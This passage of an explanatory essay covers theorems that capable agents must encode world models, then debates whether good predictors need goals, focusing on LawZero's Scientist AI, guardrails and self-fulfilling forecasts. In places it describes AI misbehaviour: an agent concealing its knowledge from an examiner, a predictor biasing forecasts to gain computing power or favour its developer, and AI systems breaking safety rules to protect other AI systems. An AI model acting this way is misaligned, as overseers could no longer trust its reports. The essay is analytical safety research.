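| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | Right |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Right |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | Right |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | Right |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Left |

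The best agent switches from right to left at k = 4, so the examiner estimates the probability as 4/5, or 0.8. This estimate is exact only by luck, because five attempts can produce only multiples of 0.2. An agent in a maze where the probability was 0.75 would switch at the same place. More attempts give a finer estimate. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the examiner recovers the whole transition function from the agent's opening moves alone.

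### How accurate does the model have to be?

An agent that isn't perfect may switch too early or too late. But a failure rate of δ limits the mistake, because the agent can choose the less likely half of the goal only if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the other half. The switch therefore can't be very far from the average number of successes. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

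|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for making the turn and one for its result, and the opening turn adds one more. So five attempts make a goal of depth 11, and fifty make a goal of depth 101.

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is (n − 1) × 0.5, so the bound is 1/√(n − 1). This is about 0.32 at depth 11 and 0.10 at depth 101. The table gives the bound for other failure rates at the same transition probability.

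| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.32 is large enough for an agent to treat a fair coin as one that lands heads four times in five. But the bound is conservative. If we calculate the probabilities directly, as we did for the maze, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must switch at k = 2 or 3 with five attempts, which gives an error of 0.1. With fifty attempts, it must switch between 23 and 27, which gives an error of at most 0.04.

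More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible needs a fairly accurate model if it maintains that level on goals a thousand steps deep. Long goals magnify small differences in probability, so an agent whose estimates were slightly wrong would often choose a half of the goal that had almost no chance of success.

Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.5 and a depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself. Such an agent could be competent at a very wide range of goals and still act as though the event never happens, even if the event is, for example, an action breaking the machine one time in a hundred.

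Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure can work well even when the proof doesn't apply.

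The researchers gave these agents a learned model and a planner, then recovered the model from the agents' choices alone, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a model will acquire one. The use of a learned model may also explain why deeper questions barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose average error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error presumably came from the agents' own mistakes about the world.

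### Why can't the examiner just keep going deeper?

For any fixed failure rate below 1, the formula gives an estimate as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough. But an agent's failure rate doesn't stay fixed as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a deep enough goal on which it exceeds that rate.

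Suppose an agent knows all the odds but loses 1% of its chance of success at each attempt because it sometimes stumbles. After 100 attempts, it achieves about 37% of what a perfect agent would, and the bound for a probability of 0.5 is 0.08. After 400 attempts, it achieves less than 2%, and the bound rises to 0.19. The guarantee gets worse with more attempts, even though the agent's knowledge is perfect throughout.

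The bound depends on overall success, so poor execution weakens it just as ignorance does. The examiner's estimate may still be very accurate, because it uses only the agent's first move, and an agent can get that move right and make mistakes later.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also studied agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, such as "find food on the next turn". They proved that even if such an agent is perfect at every goal of this kind, an examiner cannot infer limits on any single transition probability from its choices.

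The reason is that such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If an animal always turns left for food, its choice shows that food is at least as likely on the left as on the right. The probabilities could be 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, or 0.01 on both sides, with the animal turning left out of habit because either side is as good. In general, all the agent's choices are consistent with an environment in which every action has the same effects, and in that environment any given result could have any probability from 0 to 1.

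The agent may still have a world model. It may know the odds precisely, like the forecaster, but never face a goal that requires them. Its choices also carry information about which action is better, which is a small piece of a world model.

The result depends on the examiner knowing none of the probabilities in advance. Ramsey measured a belief by comparing a bet on rain with a bet on a coin of known odds, and the same method would work on an agent that looks one step ahead. Suppose an animal can either run left for food or spin a wheel that gives the same food 70% of the time. If it prefers to run left, it puts the chance of finding food there at 70% or more. With a sequence of attempts, the examiner doesn't need the wheel and can use the number of successes as the scale.

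### Agents that randomise or can't see

The assumptions that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random rule out most real systems. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The proof works for an agent that randomises only if its failure rate is below one half. For example, suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose its opening turn and then does everything right. The chances of the two halves of the goal add up to 1, so the agent succeeds half the time whatever the odds in the maze. Its failure rate on these goals is never more than 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the world. The worked example with a failure rate of 0.5 therefore holds only for agents that don't randomise.

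When the failure rate is below one half, randomising weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. For a failure rate of 0.4, a probability of 0.5 and fifty attempts, Cifuentes's bound is 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The result also extends to agents with limited senses. For example, an animal in the maze that can't tell one place from another can still complete the examiner's goals by wandering at random, because it will eventually make the required left turns and there is no time limit. Only its first turn requires knowledge. To choose that turn well, the animal has to know the odds of finding food on the left, even though it will never know where it is or whether it has succeeded.

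Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and traces it to the way the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent can perceive, an agent for which everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the odds. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time. The theorem is correct, but for an agent that can't see, the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the agent performs well. It is hard to imagine how such an agent could have come to do so, since nothing it perceives could have taught it the odds.

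Cifuentes also made the goals much simpler. With fifty attempts, the original either-or goal covers about a million billion possible sequences of success and failure. The new goals cover only two sequences, all successes or all failures.

In the maze, the examiner could let the animal choose between finding food on several left turns in a row and finding an empty dish on a single left turn. The chance of an empty dish is 0.2, while the chance of food is 0.8⁷, or 0.21, for seven turns in a row and 0.17 for eight. If the animal accepts seven in a row but refuses eight, the examiner can infer that the probability of food is between 0.797 and 0.812. For agents that don't randomise and fail less than half the time, the worst error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than in the original bound. An agent's choices can therefore reveal a model even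 if the agent isn't good at an astronomical number of complicated goals.

### New goals and new environments

In these theorems, the goal changes while the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier studied the opposite case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent has one known goal and makes one decision, and the environment changes.

Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing which arm holds the food. The examiner announces that, with probability q, someone will put the food in the right arm, and that it will otherwise be left to chance, which puts it in the left arm with probability 0.8. The overall probability that the food is on the left is then (1 − q) × 0.8, so the agent should guess left until q reaches 0.375 and right after that. If the agent switches there, the examiner can recover the 0.8 by dividing 0.5 by 1 − 0.375.

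Changing other parts of the environment shows what the agent thinks causes what. In the maze with a lamp above each arm, the examiner might announce that someone will switch on the right lamp by hand. Only an agent that thinks the lamp attracts the food will change its guess to the right arm.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the best decisions under every such change determine a complete causal model of whatever affects the agent's score. The model includes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the examiner recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the shortfall is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after a change.

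The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but not its average. A more important restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers guessing where the food is but not running through a maze or steering a car. The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the agent responds well to every change the examiner announces.

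Richens and colleagues later compared the two kinds of flexibility and found that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If the food and the lamp appear at the same moment, a transition function gives the probability of each combination, such as "food on the left, left lamp on". That is enough to plan for any goal about food and lamps, but it doesn't specify which controls the other. The agent needs that causal information only when someone interferes with one of them.

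What an agent must know about the world depends on what "capable" means. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs to know which action is best. An agent with many multi-step goals needs to know the transition function, at least approximately, and one that has to adapt when someone changes the environment also needs to know what causes what.

### Is the model in the agent or only in its choices?

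The maze procedure recovers a probability from six opening moves. Those moves could come from a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. The table would contain no probabilities, and the agent could not use it to answer "How likely is food on the left?" But the examiner could work out the answer from six of its entries.

Richens and colleagues proved that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains. The theorem refutes the idea that an agent could be good at a wide range of long goals while its behaviour carried no information about how the world changes. It doesn't refute Brooks if his point was that a robot needs no separate, explicit map.

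Like Block's table of replies, a table for so many goals would be impossibly large, so a real agent must use something more compact. Estimates of the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate, and the storage limit in Wentworth's theorem is another reason to expect them. This argument is about what is practical and isn't part of the proof. To show that a particular network contains such estimates and uses them, researchers would have to edit its internal activity and see whether its plans change, as they did with the Othello networks.

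The either-or goals also give the agent no time to learn, because its first move commits it before it has found anything out. An agent that starts out ignorant but learns quickly could do badly on these goals and still do well on many ordinary tasks, just as a visitor to a strange town can reach the station by asking the way. So the theorems concern what an agent has already learned, or inherited from its designers, by the time it receives the goal.

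### Agents that are good at some things

Most agents are specialists to some degree, and a specialist's model can be badly wrong about anything its tasks don't depend on, as MuZero's is. The original theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that fails completely at even one goal, because its failure rate is then 1.

Lu and colleagues proved a local version. For each transition, they define a set of goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on that transition's probability and no other. If an agent does well at those goals, its policy must encode that probability accurately, however inaccurately it represents the rest of the world. They have in mind tasks such as shopping on a website, where success often depends on a single step like logging in or submitting the order.

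Unlike the original guarantee, theirs includes an error from the failure rate that doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this error is about 0.03. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An examiner can therefore use it to confirm that an agent knows a fact the examiner already knows, but not to learn a new fact from the agent.

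The original theorem defines failure rates relative to the best possible agent, and calculating how well that agent could do generally requires the true transition function. An examiner can run the recovery procedure without that function, but then can't be sure how far to trust the result.

### A floor under the world model

A general agent that succeeds at a wide range of long goals must therefore have a world model that encodes common transitions with reasonable accuracy. The required accuracy rises as the goals get longer or the failures rarer. But an accurate model doesn't guarantee success, since the forecaster at the maze can have a perfect model and achieve nothing.

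This means that an agent can't succeed broadly with a poor model of the world. An experimenter can damage a specialist's knowledge of things it never uses without hurting its performance, but much damage to a general agent's knowledge would make it worse at some of its goals. If many general agents took a test of prediction and a test of success, the two scores would probably rise together among the best agents, but that correlation would not show that the tests measure the same thing.

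The theorems, though, tie the minimum quality of an agent's model to its success rate, not to its goal-directedness. The animal that sometimes misremembers the good arm is fully goal-directed, but it fails more often than a better-informed animal, so the minimum for its model is lower. An agent with high or low goal-directedness can therefore have a good or bad model, and the theorems give no reason to expect the two scores to correlate.

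The recovery procedure is also a new way to measure a world model, including in systems that don't state probabilities. It requires a policy and a known goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning requires a policy and a known model. Richens and colleagues note that it also works if the agent is competent only according to its own beliefs. The examiner then recovers those beliefs, whether true or false, and can score them against what happens.

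But this measurement assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given, so it isn't fully independent of goal-directedness. The questions allow a partial check of that assumption. When k is 5, "at most five successes in five" is certain and "more than five" is impossible, whatever the odds in the maze. An agent that chooses the impossible option either hasn't understood the goal or isn't pursuing it. The examiner can tell this without knowing anything about the agent's world model.

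The check would not catch an agent that wanted to hide what it knew. Such an agent could answer the extreme questions correctly and choose on all the others as though the probability of food were 0.2, so the examiner would recover 0.2. If the agent then had to play the goals out, it would fail at many of them, but so would an agent that really believed the figure was 0.2.

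## Must a good predictor pursue goals?

The forecaster at the maze gives exactly the right probabilities and has no goals. An enormous table of the correct probabilities for every possible history would have no goals either, so no theorem could show that every good predictor pursues them. The dispute is about predictors that someone could build. A predictor that is good at many subjects might need goals to get that way, or might pick them up during training.

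*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good predictor needs no goals, using the laws of physics as its model. Anyone who knows the laws and the present state of a system can work out its future state, and gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is under the tree. A good simulator of these laws would predict without preferring any outcome. This is strong evidence that prediction doesn't require preference, but weaker evidence about general predictors, because programmers give a simulator its laws, whereas a general predictor has to learn them and decide which ones matter for each question.

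Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a classifier trained on the log score has no goal, but it would have one if its developers counted some outcomes double. In the maze, doubling the weight of trials with food on the left would raise the best-scoring forecast of food on the left from 0.8 to 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. That forecast is biased, but the bias is hard to see as a goal because it does nothing to bring food to the left arm.

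### A scientist with no stake in the answer

Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, which treats intelligence, available actions and goals as the three pillars of agency. Their planned system, Scientist AI, is meant to be very intelligent but have few available actions and no goals. They want to remove two sources of unintended goals: text written by people who had goals, and training that rewards a system for the effects of its answers.

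Scientist AI would learn from training data rewritten so that every claim has a source. If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to state it too. Scientist AI would instead learn from records such as "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which are true even when the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would appear as plain facts. To explain why someone wrote a claim, the system has to consider, among other things, whether the claim is true. Users would then ask about the facts themselves rather than what a person would write.

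For the second, no part of training may depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. It also rules out choosing between versions of the system by how accurate their forecasts were after release, because a version could score well by influencing events. The system still learns to predict the consequences of actions, including its own answers.

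The design also separates a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, from an estimator, which gives probabilities. For a mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch a proof and the estimator judge how likely each step is to be correct. Fornasiere and colleagues require neutrality only of the estimator. They think it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally.

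That argument is more convincing for mathematics, where anyone can check a complete proof whoever wrote it, than for evidence, where omissions matter. Suppose two facts each double the odds of a hypothesis and two others each halve them. Starting from even odds, an estimator given all four facts assigns the hypothesis a probability of 0.5. If the generator outputs only the two favourable facts, an estimator that doesn't allow for the selection assigns it 0.8.

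Nobody has yet tested a complete system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

A network could acquire goals even if nothing in its training rewarded them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal for Scientist AI, acknowledges that agentic behaviour could arise in several subtle ways. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument that their estimator, the Predictor, is unlikely to become dangerous in this way.

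In this set-up, a guardrail checks each of the Predictor's answers before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit. The standard for this judgment is what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the training data.

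The researchers group all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor, which is an average over the bands, is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a million. If R is still one in a billion but C is a billion, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

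They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^(−20,000). The researchers call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors could be far from independent, since a Predictor with a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might make all 10,000. Such a belief is much less rare than 10,000 independent errors.

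Training might find dangerous Predictors even if they are rare, because it can find things that random search almost never would. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, estimates that random moves would follow a winning strategy in Go with a probability of about 10^(−200). Programs still learn to win because their developers reward winning. The argument for a small C is that Scientist AI's training contains no such reward for harm. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only if something that training does reward were correlated with being dangerous, for example if the networks that predict best are also the ones that plan.

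Bengio and colleagues also state the ban on rewarding effects as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. They point out that this protection has a gap. In their example, forecasts nudge a marker left or right along a line. A Predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the marker to a chosen point on the right, but it can still steer it to the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

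The argument also assumes that the prior probabilities and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody has selected them to make honest forecasts cause harm. It assumes too that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use, which doesn't follow from each answer being safe on its own. The researchers describe what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it.

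The theorem covers only danger that comes from the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse good forecasts, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors.

### Experiments and trains of thought

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, accept the distinction between prediction and steering but doubt that anyone can build a very good predictor that doesn't steer. To predict the physical world, a scientist may have to design an experiment, start building it, realise it needs stronger magnets and change the plan. They argue that deciding what to think about next is also a kind of steering, because clear thinking requires choosing suitable tools and organising thoughts around longer-term aims.

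A related objection is that nobody can, in general, learn causes from observation alone. In the maze with the lamps, for example, an observer would have to switch a lamp on by hand to learn whether the lamp attracts the food or the food controls the lamp.

But the predictor doesn't have to run experiments itself. If its training data include an experimenter's notes about switching on the left lamp and finding food on the right, it can reject the theory that lamps attract food. People have published the results of a vast number of experiments, and a predictor can learn from these without sharing the experimenters' goals. Some assumptions also help, such as that causes come before their effects.

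Where no such records exist, Scientist AI would average over the theories that fit the old evidence rather than look for new evidence. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the two theories about the lamp, and someone asks where the food will be after an experimenter switches on the left lamp. One theory gives a probability of 0.8 for the left arm and the other gives 1, so its forecast is 0.9. If the food really controls the lamp, this forecast scores −0.79 bits on average, compared with −0.72 for a forecaster who knew that.

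The loss is small here, but it would be larger on questions where the theories disagree more. A single trial with the food on the right would show which theory is right, so a predictor that can't experiment will do worse on some questions than one that can. Bengio accepts this by comparing Scientist AI to a theoretical scientist rather than an experimental one. People, or a separate program, could use Scientist AI's forecasts to plan experiments and add the results to the data for a later version.

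The point about choosing thoughts is harder to answer, because a system has to choose them while it works on a question and can't leave that to the next version. In Scientist AI, the generator chooses the thoughts. If it steers its reasoning well, the system contains some pursuit of goals, even if the part that gives the probabilities has none. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore probably right that excellent prediction on hard questions needs steering somewhere in the system, but this doesn't imply that the system must pursue a particular outcome for the bridge it is asked about.

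### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor may also have a reason to steer events if its forecasts affect them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with two outcomes. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. Customers read the forecast, so if the system announces a probability of *q*, the real probability becomes

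f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1) × (q − 0.6) × (q − 0.9)

Three forecasts are accurate when the newspaper publishes them: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table also shows the average log score for these and for two exaggerated forecasts.

| Published probability of a run | Real probability after publication | Average log score in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.97 |
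| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.36 |

A system that maximised its log score would forecast a run with a probability of about 0.97, which would make a run 94% likely, even though a forecast of 0.1 would probably have left the bank standing. It would do this even if it had no interest in banks, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict, and in this example a forecast can make a run slightly more certain than it can make the bank's survival.

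The best-scoring forecast isn't accurate, since 0.97 is higher than 0.94. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is typical. For every scoring rule under which honest forecasts normally score best, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though exactly one forecast would be accurate. If there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to an accurate one, but no rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

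The incentive exists only if training rewards the score that a forecast earns after it has influenced events. A language model that learns to predict finished text has no such incentive, because its forecasts can't change what the author wrote. But forecasts can still influence events without that reward. Suppose developers replace each forecast with the frequency of bank runs that followed it. A forecast that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.25 and then towards 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.72 and then towards 0.9. The starting forecast determines whether a run becomes likely or unlikely, even though the procedure doesn't aim at either result.

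One remedy is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a run would be if nobody saw the answer. An examiner can score the system by sometimes keeping its answer hidden until the outcome is known. The answer can't affect the outcome on those occasions, so the system scores best by answering honestly.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading the answer changes the situation it describes. For example, if a run has a probability of 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast, but publishing that figure lowers the probability to 0.25, the published forecast is wrong.

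Fornasiere and colleagues use a different counterfactual. During training, they would ask how probable a run would be if the system answered *q*, for many values of *q*. These probabilities give the whole curve, and none of them requires the system to choose what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

The system still needs a way to choose among forecasts that would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues have the program around the Predictor make this choice, rather than the Predictor itself. The program must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm, so the choice is openly a decision about the world.

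Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities, picked by a fixed mathematical rule. If readers react to sets in a regular enough way, the set is an interval from the probability with no forecast to the probability that repeated forecasting would reach. For the bank, the interval would be 0.1 to 0.3. This is less precise than a single number, but the system can't use it to choose which future happens.

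### Predicting people who have goals

People write to persuade, sell, threaten and plead, so a model that predicts their writing well has to predict how they pursue goals. Suppose a language model is given half a story about an accountant who is about to lose his job, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the accountant deleting the company's files. That is only a forecast about a character, but if a program samples continuations using the model's probabilities and carries out the actions in them on a real computer, it will delete files in about three runs out of ten.

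Fornasiere and colleagues don't consider a model of human text goal-directed as a predictor, but they note that it often behaves like an agent when someone samples from it, because it imitates people, who are agents.

Imitation might explain some behaviour that doesn't serve any goal the user set. *AI Safety* gives the example of AI systems that break safety rules to protect other AI systems. The imitation explanation is a hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues also blame later training that rewards models for pleasing evaluators. Comparing a model before and after that training would help separate the two causes.

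LawZero replies that attributing claims to their sources keeps predicting what someone will do separate from acting as that person. Scientist AI could estimate how likely the accountant is to delete the files without continuing the story as the accountant. This should reduce imitation, though the researchers say they still have to test whether the distinction holds in subjects with few verified facts.

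Even an honest predictor can become part of an agent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio explained that one can ask such a predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and then take the best one. In the maze, the forecaster could give a 0.8 probability of finding food after turning left and 0.2 after turning right. One line of code that picks the larger number would turn it into a planner that seeks food. A line that picks the smaller number would make the planner avoid food, without changing the forecasts. The predictor and the goal are separate parts of the mechanism, but the combined system pursues goals and can be as dangerous as the goal it is given.

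### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to challenge the distinction between understanding the world and pursuing goals. Like predictive processing, it describes perception and action as two ways of reducing surprise, where an observation is more surprising the less probable it was. It also treats preferences as expectations, so an animal that likes food gives a high prior probability to finding it.

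Suppose the animal in the maze gives food a preferred probability of 0.9. Finding food then carries −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits of surprise, and an empty dish carries −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. The expected surprise is

Turning left: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 = 0.79

Turning right: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 3.32 = 2.69

So the animal turns left. In the T-shaped maze that Wilson and colleagues use, the agent can also look at a cue first. If the cue always revealed where the food was, looking at it would lower the expected surprise to 0.15 bits. The full theory also assigns extra value to actions that reduce uncertainty, so an agent may explore even before it knows how the information will be useful.

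In the dark-room objection, critics argue that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, and other defenders reply that what counts as surprising depends on the animal. One that expects to be fed and warm will find hunger surprising, so it will leave the room.

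The reply works only because the animal has two sets of probabilities, its forecasts and its preferences. Suppose it knows the dark room never has food. Measured against its accurate forecasts, staying in the room carries no surprise and turning left carries 0.72 bits, so it should stay. But if surprise is measured against its preferred probability of 0.9 for food, staying carries 3.32 bits and turning left only 0.79, so it should leave.

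The preferred 0.9 acts as a utility function, not a forecast. Keeping it after a week without food wouldn't make the animal a bad forecaster. On this scale, food is worth log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, more than an empty dish, and maximising that utility also favours the left arm. Active inference therefore gives one account of how an animal uses beliefs and preferences, but it still needs both. The agent that Wilson and colleagues describe stores them separately.

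Some theorists go further and hold that the brain has only one kind of expectation, which serves as both forecast and desire. That would deny the separation between understanding and goals instead of redescribing it. Experiments can test this claim. If it were true, feeding an animal until it was full should change its forecast of which arm of a maze held the food.

### Having a goal and using one

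A detective trying to predict where a burglar will strike next may consider that the burglar wants jewellery. She herself wants to see a map of recent burglaries because it would improve her forecast. She may also want the burglar to strike in a street where the police are waiting. Of these three goals, only the last gives her a reason to publish a false forecast.

A model of human text represents goals like the burglar's and can predict them without adopting them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, getting stronger magnets is a goal like getting the map, because someone pursues it to produce a prediction. Such a goal can end when the question is answered, but it may extend further, since more computing power would improve almost any forecast. Bengio warns that if training rewarded accuracy after release, a system could gain by biasing its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing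 power. Getting computing power would then have become a goal in its own right, or at least a reason to deceive.

An examiner can't tell from accuracy alone whether a system is choosing its forecasts to pursue a goal. Announcing 0.97 for the bank run would be easy to catch, because the system's honest answer to "What would happen if you said 0.97?" is 0.94. But forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, with the same log score. A system that always chose whichever one raised its developer's share price could be perfectly accurate and still be pursuing a goal. To detect this, the examiner would have to collect many questions with more than one self-fulfilling answer and check whether the system's choices favour the same kind of outcome.
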